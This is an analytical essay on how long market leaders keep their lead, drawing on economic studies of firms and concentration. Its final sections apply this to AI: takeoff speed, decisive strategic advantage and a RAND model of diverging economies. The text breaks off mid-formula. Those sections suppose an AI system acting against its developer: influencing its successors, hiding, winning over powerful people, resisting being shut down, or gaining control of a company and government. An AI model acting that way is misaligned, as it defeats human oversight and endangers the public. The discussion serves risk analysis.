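Whether a 20-year lead is long depends on how long one would expect it to last if the leader had no special advantage. The economist John Sutton pointed out that the two sides of the debate had never agreed on such a benchmark, so followers of the business historian Alfred Chandler, who stressed the lasting capabilities of large firms, could call 20 years long, while followers of Schumpeter could call it short. In *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (2007), Sutton compared real leaders with what random movement would produce. A 2004 version of the paper sets out the tests in full.

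Sutton collected 23 years of market shares, beginning in the mid-1970s, for the leading firms in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, including beer, margarine, cash registers and photocopiers. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there, with only one between leading firms in these industries in 25 years. In American or British data, it would be hard to tell whether a firm had gained share by growing or by buying a competitor.

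He first measured how much market shares change from year to year. Large firms had larger swings than small ones, but the typical swing grew only with the square root of the firm's share. If a firm with 9 percent of the market typically gains or loses 1.2 percentage points in a year, a firm with four times that share, 36 percent, typically gains or loses only twice as much, 2.4 points. One explanation is that a big firm sells more products, and a good year for one product partly cancels a bad year for another.

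We can use this regularity to estimate how often a runner-up would overtake the leader by luck. Suppose the leader has 36 percent of the market and the runner-up has 25 percent, with typical yearly swings of 2.4 and 2 points. Suppose also that neither firm is better than the other and that past gains don't predict future ones. The runner-up then has only about a 30 percent chance of being ahead in at least one of the next 15 yearly counts. If the leader stayed in front for all 15 years, most people would probably assume that something was protecting it.

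Sutton ran this kind of simulation for each industry, using its actual market shares and yearly changes. If only chance were at work, the second firm would be expected to overtake the leader in 14.7 of the 45 industries over 15 years, with a 95 percent range of 9.4 to 18.9. The second firm actually did so in 11. The shortfall came after the first five years. The runner-up took the lead in nine industries during those five years, close to the predicted 8.2, but in only two more over the next ten, compared with a predicted 6.5. Sutton repeated the exercise from three other starting dates, and for two of them the number of overtakings was below the predicted range.

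Sutton's other test did not depend on the size of the yearly swings. If two firms are level at some date and only chance moves them, there is an even chance that the lead will change hands in the second half of the remaining period. He had 18 industries in which the firms had drawn level early enough to check. Chance alone would give nine changes on average, but there were five. Five or fewer would occur by chance about 4.8 percent of the time. With only 18 industries, this is suggestive but not strong evidence that the lead changes hands less often than chance alone would produce.

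Leaders lasted somewhat longer than chance predicts, but chance accounts for most of their persistence. It predicts that about 30 of the 45 leaders would stay ahead of their closest rival for 15 years, and 34 did. Switching costs and economies of scale may still matter, because Sutton's test shows only whether leaders last longer than their initial margin and their industry's yearly swings in market share would suggest, and both may result from those advantages. If customers find it hard to switch, for example, market shares change slowly, so the benchmark itself predicts a long lead.

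Sutton also doubted that a single force explained the extra persistence. Margarine makers constantly brought out new varieties, but their market shares hardly moved because competitors quickly copied every success. In beer, years of competition over bottles and cans changed little. Then Asahi, the fourth-largest brewer, introduced a dry beer in the 1980s, its rivals were slow to respond, and it rose to second place. Shares of the cash register market swung widely as electronics replaced mechanical parts. Sutton concluded that his result was an average of many different histories and might not hold for another set of industries. In his published article, he claims only that "at least some industries" have longer-lasting leaders than chance would produce.

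No company that entered one of Sutton's industries during the period overtook the leader, but in the nine cases, newcomers such as Conner, Google and Facebook did so within about ten years. Sutton's industries may be more typical of business in general, but he could include only those with consistent records for over two decades, which favors markets that nothing had replaced. In color film, one of his industries, the leader was secure when the data ended in 1999, but digital cameras destroyed most of the market over the next ten years.

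### Why stock indexes are a poor guide

Articles about business turnover often cite how quickly companies drop out of a stock index such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't show whether a company still leads its market. An index ranks companies mainly by what investors think they are worth, and a company can leave it without losing a single customer. Wrigley, for example, led the American chewing gum market in both 1923 and 1997. It left the S&P 500 in 2008 because the sweet maker Mars had bought it, but its departure would be counted as a decline.

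An index also has a fixed number of places, so if ten software companies grow large enough to join, ten others have to leave, even if they still lead their own markets. In November 2024 Nvidia replaced Intel in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies. This reflected how much more valuable AI processors had become, but Nvidia had not replaced Intel as a maker of PC processors. A company that has lost its market can also stay in an index for years if it is large and has other businesses. Index turnover is therefore some evidence of which industries are growing, but little evidence of how long market leaders last.

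### What happens to pioneers

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, identified two problems with the survey evidence for the common assumption that the first company to sell a new product will lead its market. In the main survey database, pioneers had average market shares of about 29 percent, and almost half were market leaders. But the database included only businesses that had survived, and those businesses reported for themselves whether they had been pioneers. Just over half said they had, sometimes including several competitors in the same market.

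Golder and Tellis instead looked for the first seller in articles and books written when each market was new. The difference can be large. In the 1960s the business press called Howard Johnson's the pioneer of restaurant franchising, a description that many people would now give to McDonald's. In the 36 product categories where they could identify the first seller, they found:

| | First company to sell the product | Leader when the market began to grow quickly |
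|---|---|---|
| No longer selling the product under its original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Market leader at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

Pioneers in the 16 markets that began after the Second World War typically led for only five years. MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM, and Ampex sold video recorders more than ten years before Sony's Betamax. Bell's telephone company was one of only four pioneers that still led. The sample probably overstates how well pioneers do, because Golder and Tellis deliberately included seven categories with companies widely known as pioneers, such as Xerox in copiers. In several of these categories, an earlier company turned out to have been first.

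The companies in the last column entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the postwar markets. Golder and Tellis picked these companies because they had already become leaders, and many other late entrants failed, so the averages don't show that a company should wait. The study covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, or ten per category, so a brand chosen at random would have about a 10 percent chance of being the leader. The pioneers were leaders in 11 percent of cases, about the same as the average brand.

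Steven Shugan, in a comment published alongside Ratchford's *Quality May Not Win* (2009), adds that some late entrants never appear in the data. A company may spend years developing a product, then abandon it because competitors have raised the standard. His example is 3dfx, once the leading maker of graphics cards for PCs, which went bankrupt after its next generation of cards was several months late. The lead then alternated between ATI and Nvidia, depending on which released each new generation first. Being early with the next version may therefore matter even in markets where being first with the original product does not. Studies of market share also leave out the good profits a pioneer can earn while it has the market to itself.

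### Technology products

Technology leaders seem to lose their place sooner than others. In *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, from the Tuck School of Business, Golder says that a leader in a mature market can expect to last 11 to 16 years, and a technology leader less. His study with Tellis found that 67 percent of pioneers in durable goods had failed, compared with 28 percent in products such as food and detergent. They attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

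The most detailed evidence comes from *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009). It studied 19 markets for personal computer products, including word processors, spreadsheets, web browsers and processors, chosen because network effects should be strong there. Quality was measured by converting computer magazines' reviews into scores from 2 to 10. Market leadership changed often, and a new leader in quality usually later became the market leader. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) add that better products took the lead within three to five years of entering. The average lead lasted from two years in browsers to 5.5 years in operating systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Quality Drives the Rise and Fall of High-Tech Products*.

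Those averages understate how long such leads last, because the data cover too few years. The browser data run from 1994 to 1999 and the PC operating system data from 1986 to 1996, so the study could not record a lead of more than six years in browsers or 11 in operating systems. Internet Explorer had only just overtaken Netscape when the browser data ended, and it stayed ahead for more than ten years. All the figures also come from young markets, most of which were growing by more than 15 percent a year. Sony and MySpace also lost directly to rivals in young markets.

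Ratchford accepts that quality usually won in these 19 markets but doubts that it overcomes network effects in general. The sample includes only products that somebody thought worth launching. If a company with a better operating system decided it could not beat Windows and never launched, its product would not be in the data. He also notes that DOS and Windows had led for more than 25 years without being clearly better than the alternatives. In other markets, a challenger could avoid the network effect instead of overcoming it. Microsoft made Excel compatible with files from Lotus, the earlier leader in spreadsheets, so customers who switched could keep using their old work.

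The effects of quality and distribution are also hard to separate in the browser case. Internet Explorer improved a great deal before it passed Netscape, but Microsoft's hold over PC manufacturers also helped it do so, and magazine reviews can't show how much each contributed.

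## Whether leaders have become harder to displace since 1980

Golder, Irwin and Mitra found that leading consumer brands lasted longer in earlier eras than in recent ones. Many economists, however, think leading firms have become more secure since about 2000. People who argue this often treat three claims as one: that the largest firms have a bigger share of sales, that they set prices further above cost, and that rivals displace them less often. Only the third claim is about whether leaders keep their lead, and it has the least data behind it.

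### Bigger shares

The best-known study of American industries is "The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen. They used data from 1982 to 2012 from the Economic Census, the government's five-yearly survey of American businesses. Over that period, the average share of sales going to an industry's four largest firms rose from about 38 to 43 percent in manufacturing and from about 15 to 30 percent in retail. The economists attribute this to "superstar firms", very productive companies that win more business as customers find it easier to compare products. These firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages, so their growth helps explain why workers' share of national income has fallen.

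Corporate concentration began rising long before 1982. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax records from 1918 to 2018. Since the early 1930s, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations has risen from 70 to 97 percent, and the share held by the largest 0.1 percent from 47 to 88 percent. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. The internet can therefore explain only part of the increase.

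A company can be among the largest 0.1 percent without leading any market. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and they found no long-run trend in profits as a share of sales.

The increase has been smaller in Europe. *Exploring the evolution and the state of competition in the EU* (Calligaris, Chaves and colleagues, 2024), an OECD report, covered 127 industries in 18 countries. The average share of an industry's four largest firms rose by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, though fewer industries were very highly concentrated in 2019 than in 2000.

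### National industries and actual markets

Concentration can rise nationally while it falls in every town. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have two independent hardware stores that split local sales equally. A national chain then opens a store in every town and takes a third of the sales. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index in each town falls from 5,000 to 3,333, because three stores now share the sales instead of two. The national index rises from 500 to 1,333, because one company now has a third of the country's sales.

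Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter reported in 2021 that local concentration had fallen across much of the American economy. But according to Calligaris and colleagues' review of the literature, Autor and coauthors found in 2023 that local concentration had fallen only in employment and had risen in sales. The two groups used different data, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

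Measured concentration also depends on whether the figures include imports. Mary Amiti and Sebastian Heise added foreign companies' sales to the American figures and found that concentration in manufacturing was flat between 1992 and 2012.

Official industries are also broader than the markets in which customers choose. They group firms that make things in similar ways, so toothpaste and laundry detergent may fall in the same industry. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Zhang measured concentration in narrower American product markets. They found that it was higher than in industries, but fell in the median market between 1994 and 2019. When they combined the same products into industries, concentration rose over that period. They attribute the difference to large firms expanding into neighboring products, much as the hardware chain expanded into new towns.

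This explanation seems to fit Europe less well. *Concentration and business dynamics in product markets* (Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025) found that concentration rose in both industries and product markets between 2012 and 2021. Most of the companies' sales growth came from products and countries where they already operated.

### Higher margins

"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" (2020), by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, estimated how far American companies' prices exceed marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Companies don't publish their marginal costs, so the economists inferred the ratio of price to marginal cost, or markup, from company accounts:

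markup = (percentage rise in output from 1 percent more inputs) × sales ÷ spending on those inputs

Suppose a company has sales of $150 and spends $85 on materials and factory labor. If 1 percent more of both would raise its output by 0.85 percent, the extra inputs would cost 85 cents and the extra output would sell for about $1.28. The markup is therefore 1.5, meaning the price is 50 percent above marginal cost.

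Applying this method to publicly listed companies, De Loecker and his coauthors found that the average markup rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median company's markup hardly changed. The average rose because the highest markups grew and companies with high markups gained sales.

One objection is that the main estimates leave out overheads such as marketing, management and much software. If the company in the example replaced $15 of factory labor with $15 of software, its measured markup would rise from 1.5 to 1.82 even though its prices and total costs had not changed. James Traina found a much smaller increase in markups when he included overheads. De Loecker and his coauthors reply that average profits also rose, from about 1 to 8 percent of sales, which would not have happened if the higher markups had only covered higher overheads.

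A more technical objection is that company accounts record revenue, not the number of units sold. A company with market power has to cut its price to sell more, so its revenue rises by less than its output. Using revenue in place of output therefore underestimates what extra inputs produce. Steve Bond and colleagues showed in 2021 that in the simplest case this error exactly cancels the markup, and the formula gives 1 however much market power the company has. Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti later tested the method on data that included quantities, and concluded that revenue data give unreliable markup levels but more reliable trends. The direction of the American estimates is therefore easier to believe than the figure of 61 percent.

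Calligaris and colleagues estimate that markups in Europe rose by about 7 percent between 2000 and 2019. They discard the highest and lowest 3 percent of estimates, and the increase would be 14 percent if those were included. Markups rose least, by 3 percent, in the industries where concentration had risen most, which were those whose firms compete within one country.

Leading firms don't seem to be safer where markups are higher, either. *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) found that leading American firms were more likely to lose their place where markups were higher. Albrecht and Decker compared industries on broader measures, such as the rate at which new firms enter, and found that these did not generally fall where markups rose. One possible reason is that high margins attract challengers.

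### How often top firms lose their place

The main American evidence on displacement comes from *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021), which ranked the firms in each industry by sales and calculated the chance that a firm in the top four would no longer be there four years later. It also measured how often a lower-ranked firm moved into the top four.

Displacement of leaders rose for several decades after 1970, then fell sharply from about 2000. Bessen (2022) estimates in *Why disruptive innovation has declined since 2000* that the chance of displacement has fallen to less than half its late-1990s level. The size of the fall varied between industries. For banks, Bessen (2023) reports in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* that the four-year displacement rate fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s.

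The answer depends heavily on the starting date, because displacement peaked in the late 1990s. Turnover among the 100 largest firms followed the same path, according to Michel's summary of the research, and fell to lows last seen in the 1970s. Leading American firms were therefore much safer in the 2010s than in the 1990s, but it is less clear that they were safer than in 1980. Concentration rose throughout, both when displacement increased and when it fell, so it is a poor guide to how long leaders last.

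The measure counts a fall from fourth place to fifth but not from first to second, so it is only indirect evidence about market leaders. It also misses the decline of leaders whose whole industry shrinks. Bessen and colleagues mention newspapers, which lost readers and advertising to the internet. If the four largest publishers had kept their ranks throughout, they would have counted as secure. Measured displacement could therefore fall even if new markets outgrew old ones as often as before, as happened with IBM's mainframes.

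*Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares the technology that a company describes in its annual report with other companies' patents, a measure that does not depend on ranks. Companies whose technology is closer to others' new inventions tend to have falling profits, revenue and employment. The measure could in principle detect a threat from outside the industry, though it tracks damage to a firm rather than the loss of first place.

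### European leaders

The OECD team followed leading firms in 15 European countries from 2000 to 2019. On average, more than three of an industry's top four firms had also been in the top four the year before. This number barely changed in global industries. In industries where firms compete within one country or across Europe, it dipped between 2005 and 2008 and then returned to its earlier level.

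Other measures suggest a slight decline in turnover. The number of national markets in which the top four firms all kept their exact ranks rose from around 75 in 2006 to about 110 in 2018. Leading firms' market shares also changed less from year to year, except in global industries. But in industries where firms compete within one country, the average leader's size fell from 3.9 times that of the second firm to 2.7 times. By Sutton's reasoning about chance, the smaller gap should make overtaking more likely, and the smaller yearly changes in share should make it less likely.

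In their 2024 report, Calligaris and colleagues concluded that turnover among leaders was low and had fallen further. Calligaris, Criscuolo and colleagues (2025), in *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, describe it as fairly stable overall, with some signs of decline, a description that fits the figures better. Their separate 2025 study of product markets did find a decline between 2012 and 2021. It also found more turnover within product markets than within industries, so industry figures understate how often leaders are displaced in individual product markets.

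The 2024 report also shows what happened to the largest firm in each industry after one year:

| Position a year later | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| First | 80.7% |
| Second | 9.4% |
| Third | 2.1% |
| Fourth | 0.7% |
| Outside the top four | 7.1% |

At this rate, half of leaders would lose first place in a little over three years. The leading consumer brands were far more secure, and more than 95 percent of them kept their lead from one year to the next. Some of the difference probably comes from the data. A firm that is losing customers should usually fall to second or third place first, yet far more leaders dropped straight out of the top four than fell to third or fourth. Many of these firms may have merged, changed their official industry or disappeared from the database, which assigns each firm to a single industry and covers some years better than others. The figures are therefore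 more useful for comparing years than for judging how long a lead lasts.

### The case for software

Bessen attributes the American decline mainly to software that large firms develop for their own use. *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen, 2021) reports that American firms spent $234 billion on custom and in-house software in 2019. Most of the programmers work outside the big technology companies, in industries such as banking, retail and manufacturing.

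Software for tracking stock has large economies of scale, because it costs about the same to write however many stores use it. De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, built a model on this principle and fitted it to French and American data. In the model, software raises a firm's fixed costs and lowers the cost of each additional unit, so the firms that use it most can undercut newcomers, and fewer newcomers enter. Productivity grows faster at first and then more slowly.

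Bessen adds that software lets a large firm offer variety as well as low prices. Walmart's systems manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust the stock to local demand. A newcomer may have one better product but lack the means to sell and deliver thousands of others. Walmart used these systems to overtake Sears and Kmart in the 1990s and has led US general retailing since. The same technology can therefore help a challenger displace the leaders and then make that challenger harder to displace.

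The largest firms' software spending soared around 2000, just as displacement began to fall, and top firms that invested more were less likely to lose their place. Firms that expect to stay on top also have more reason to invest in expensive systems, so causation could partly run the other way. Bessen and colleagues think the investment caused most of the decline in displacement. The timing supports their explanation, but many other things changed around 2000, including the end of the internet boom. Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to* reports that spending on bought software and on research did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that big budgets in general protected the leaders. However, Michel's summary includes research among the investments that did.

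### Efficient firms, weak enforcement and slower copying

Autor and his coauthors attribute rising concentration to the best firms winning more customers, which could also explain why leaders last longer. Sharat Ganapati found that American industries that became more concentrated tended to increase productivity and output faster, without unusual price increases. In Europe, though, concentration is associated with higher prices, especially in industries where firms compete within one country. An efficient leader may also become less efficient once no rival threatens it.

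Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argue in *From Good to Bad Concentration?* that the explanation for rising concentration changed over time. They find that in the 1990s concentration rose along with productivity and tougher price competition. After 2000 it came with higher prices, lower investment and more entrenched leaders, which they see as signs of weaker competition and higher barriers to entry. Philippon has elsewhere blamed lobbying and lax antitrust enforcement.

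Bessen and colleagues found little evidence that acquisitions or lobbying made leaders harder to displace. Acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then stayed at about 0.6 per firm a year, and lobbying expenses had no clear relation to which firms kept their place. The acquisition figures are good evidence against a general wave of purchases, but they give Facebook's purchase of Instagram the same weight as any other deal and leave out exclusive contracts like Google's. Weak antitrust enforcement is a less convincing explanation for the century-long rise in concentration, because that rise continued through the strict antitrust policy of the 1950s and 1960s.

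Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, in "What Happened to US Business Dynamism?" (2023), blame the decline in dynamism on a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. In their model, a follower can catch up through its own research or by learning from the leader. For example, if research gives a follower a 5 percent chance of catching up each year and learning adds another 10 percent, catching up will take about seven years on average. If learning becomes half as effective, it will take ten. Some followers will then stop trying, and leaders will do less research because they face less competition.

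Akcigit and Ates fitted the model to American data and compared four explanations for the changes in start-up rates, markups and concentration: slower learning by followers, lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher costs of entry. Slower learning best explained the changes taken together. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred how quickly knowledge spreads from the trends they wanted to explain. They also note that a small number of firms own a growing share of patents, but that doesn't establish why followers learn less.

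In-house software is one plausible reason, because a competitor can take apart a machine or read a patent but can't easily see how Walmart's systems work. Bessen thinks turnover would recover if large firms opened their systems to others, as Amazon did when it began renting out computing power. He cites research showing that cloud services help productive young firms grow, though a firm that rents its systems can become locked in to the company that owns them.

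## Whether market dominance is a guide to an AI system's early lead

Leading American firms became harder to displace after about 2000, possibly because rivals could not copy the software those firms wrote for their own use. An AI developer could similarly keep its best models to itself. Whether that would make its lead permanent depends partly on what kind of leader it is.

A company that leads in AI is much like the firms in the earlier cases, because it needs customers, investors and chips, and governments can fine it or break it up. A country that leads can tax a whole economy, write its own laws and use an army. An AI system acting for itself would pursue its own aims instead of its developer's, so its developer would be one of its opponents.

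A company can also keep a lead that its AI system loses, as OpenAI did when o3-pro overtook o3. A system that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have to influence what its developer built next. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, point out that AI systems doing research inside a developer already have access to its most sensitive code, data and models. They warn that an attacker who took control of such a system could subtly influence later ones. A system with aims of its own could presumably try the same, though no disclosed system yet designs its successors.

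### Bostrom's front-runner

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that one AI project might get far enough ahead to dominate all the others. His argument compares the time gap between the leading project and the next with the length of the "takeoff", an AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Suppose the leading project is six months ahead. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader's AI will have finished it before the second project's AI begins. If it lasts ten years, the second project will start when the first is only a twentieth of the way through, and several projects will probably be in takeoff at the same time.

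A takeoff could be fast if an AI became good at AI research, because each improved version could then make the next improvement sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. None of the nine business cases resembles it. Intel's best years came closest, since sales of better processors paid for better factories, but that cycle took years and rivals could see it happening.

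### The argument from the Industrial Revolution

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a leader might not need a sudden takeoff to gain such an advantage. He accepted AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

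He started from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and fighter planes would easily have beaten those of 30 years earlier. He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months should be enough.

He argued that a project could build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of nine rivals has 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,050, even though the rivals have 450 secrets between them. The leader therefore doesn't have to discover more than the rest of the world combined.

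Kokotajlo expected secrets to leak only slightly faster than they do now, because spies and careless employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own. Kokotajlo also thought a project could survive for years without selling anything, as DeepMind had done on Google's money.

The military comparison is the weakest part, because the armies of 1939 depended on fuel and parts that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. He also makes an arithmetic error. In his main scenario, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for a six-month lead to equal 30 years.

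### What a secretive project gives up

Christiano replied that a project which hoards its technology also gives up the income from selling it. Suppose two projects each spend $10 billion a year on research. One sells its technology and doubles its budget every year, while the other gets a steady $10 billion a year from its backers. After three years the first is spending $80 billion a year, and the second has probably lost its lead. Christiano added that a project whose technology was good enough to outproduce everyone could gain just as much power by selling products. But he accepted that a major country might pull ahead of the others and win a war.

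Kokotajlo conceded that in a very fast-growing economy, backers who can afford the leading project one year may be too poor to afford it the next. But a government could keep funding a secret project by taxing the growing economy. This makes a decisive lead more plausible for a country than for a company.

Another participant suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn billions this way while keeping their best models' weights private, so it is easier to make money from a secret technology than Christiano's reply implies. But selling access still helps rivals, because they can learn from the models' answers.

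Even a very successful AI company is small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about $68 billion, less than 0.07 percent of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. That revenue would have to double more than ten times to match the rest of the world economy, and governments would notice long before then.

Kokotajlo answered a similar objection with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with a tiny force and took it over within about three years. Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, so his case mainly shows how a small group can exploit divisions in a large society. Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AI had taken control of the company. Market statistics are no guide to this danger because they measure sales, not political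 influence.

### Leads measured in ideas and in years

A few months after writing his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo realized that one of its key arguments was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months to catch up. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. A 30-year lead would have taken the same number at the old speed, so the faster pace has not brought the leader any closer to world domination.

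The leader can keep its three-year lead if it makes nearly all its progress by itself. He compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the same research also drives most of the follower's progress, and the leader's advantage in time shrinks quickly.

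He still thought a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive advantage if research was concentrated enough. He guessed that a single company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start might be able to gain one. This is a reason to measure each developer's share of important research, even though the figure is only a guess. At present several developers make important discoveries, and rivals learn of them through staff, publications and the models themselves. A lead would be more dangerous if one developer did much more of the research and published less of it.

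### How firms differ from AI systems

The history of markets could understate how long an AI system's lead would last, because a system that wanted to end all competition might use methods that no large company would risk. Firms usually compete within the law. Microsoft threatened computer makers to get Internet Explorer onto their machines, but it changed its contracts when a court ordered it to. Firms also want profit more than they want to eliminate every rival. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI and later in its rival Anthropic.

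But the law also protects leading firms. Google's rivals cannot seize its data centers, and courts enforce its patents and contracts. An AI system acting against its developer would have no such protection. Once people recognized it as a threat, they could cut off its electricity or erase it. Governments would have far more reason to act quickly than they had against Bell. To prevent this, the system would need to hide, win over powerful people or be strong enough to resist.

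A growing firm has to find and train staff, while each new copy of an AI model starts out as skilled as the original. Bostrom argued that the parts of an AI system, unlike employees, need not have interests of their own. Such a system could avoid conflicts like the one between IBM's mainframe and PC divisions, and it could not lose staff to rivals as firms do. This is plausible for identical copies working toward one goal, but less certain for copies with different tasks and information, or for an improved version whose aims might have changed. A system that expected its successor to have different aims would have a reason not to build it, much as an incumbent firm may hesitate to replace its own product.

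Because AI systems are easy to copy, an AI leader is also more vulnerable to theft. A thief with a model's weights and enough chips could run an equally capable system, whereas a stolen blueprint would not be enough to build ASML's machines. The leader would need chips too, and AI research does not automatically produce more of them. Even Intel, with its money and experience, once fell years behind schedule in making chips.

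The market statistics also measure a much weaker form of dominance than a decisive strategic advantage. A firm can lead its market with 30 percent of sales, but a decisive strategic advantage requires enough power to defeat everyone else together. Many leading brands have kept first place for decades, though most could not have stopped even one competitor from opening a factory. Their record therefore doesn't show that an AI leader would have a similar chance of dominating the world for that long.

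### A model of two economic blocs

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses a mathematical model of two rival economies instead of a comparison with firms. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until nothing the follower can do restores the balance in time to matter, short of a large outside shock. This does not mean the leader can rule the follower by force, since a country with a far smaller economy might still have nuclear weapons, for example.

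In the model, AI can do any work that people can. A leading bloc and a following bloc differ in the quality of their AI technology, in how widely they use it (deployment) and in how much hardware they have. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. If there is hardware to spare, what happens next depends on two equations:

yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap

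yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

Here β is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ is how much better technology increases its use. The decay rates a and b show how quickly each gap would close by itself as the follower copied and caught up. If both decay rates are positive, the gaps widen whenever β × ρ is greater than a × b. Two of Sytsma's examples have very different results:

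| | β | ρ | a | b | β × ρ | a × b | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.04 | Widen |
| Weak feedback | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Close |

If the technology gap is held at 1, the deployment gap under strong feedback settles at 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. That adds about 4 a year to the technology gap, while decay removes only 0.2. Under weak feedback, the deployment gap settles at 0.4 and adds just 0.02 a year, while decay removes 0.25.

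The strong example does not require AI to improve itself, so in principle a country could pull away just by using AI more. Nobody knows whether real feedback is close to that strong, and Sytsma says there is no precedent from which to estimate β or ρ. The model measures gaps in logarithms, so with a β of 0.9, using AI 2.7 times as intensively as the follower would by itself multiply the leader's relative technology by about 2.5 in a year. The best measurement of learning from use in the earlier cases shows a much smaller effect, as even all of Google's search data would improve Bing's results only slightly.

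In the strong example, the technology gap eventually doubles about once a year as long as hardware is plentiful. The gap is measured as a logarithm, so each doubling squares the ratio between the leader's technology and its rival's. A leader whose technology was twice as good would have technology 4 times as good after a year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could stop growing at some very large size.

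### Why most of the simulations diverge

Sytsma ran the full model, including hardware limits, 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The two blocs converged in about 20 percent of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had positive technology feedback, meaning that the leader's better AI helps it improve AI faster, which widens the technology gap further. This corresponds to a negative value of a in the equations above. In 80 of the other 82 runs, the gap grew that large because the leader spent its higher income on hardware, which let it use more AI and learn more from it.

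Much of this divergence results from the choice of values. Technology feedback was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the range is positive. In this model, any positive value makes the gaps widen, whatever the other values are. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore had to diverge.

More than half of the remaining 1,500 or so converged, and only about 5 percent reached a hundredfold gap. Without self-reinforcing technology, the model's results are therefore closer to the business cases, in which some leads grow but very few become overwhelming.

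Sytsma set the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up to itself. Kokotajlo and Christiano had disagreed about the last assumption, whether a leader can keep its gains private. The calculation produces a fixed yearly difference in growth, but the model applies it as a percentage of the existing gap, so large leads grow faster than the assumptions justify.

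The model is still useful for comparing what a follower could do. In one set of simulations, the follower intervened once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest measures, which restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and learning from use, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without positive technology feedback, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Acting earlier helped more, and a country that waits for proof that AI is improving itself may have few good options left.

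Sytsma considers only countries that stay in control of their AI. He leaves out AI systems that escape control or pursue their own aims, so his percentages don't measure how likely such a system would be to keep a lead.

### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

AI already does a lot of the work of building AI, and several leading developers report that it writes most of their new code. Whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

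Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

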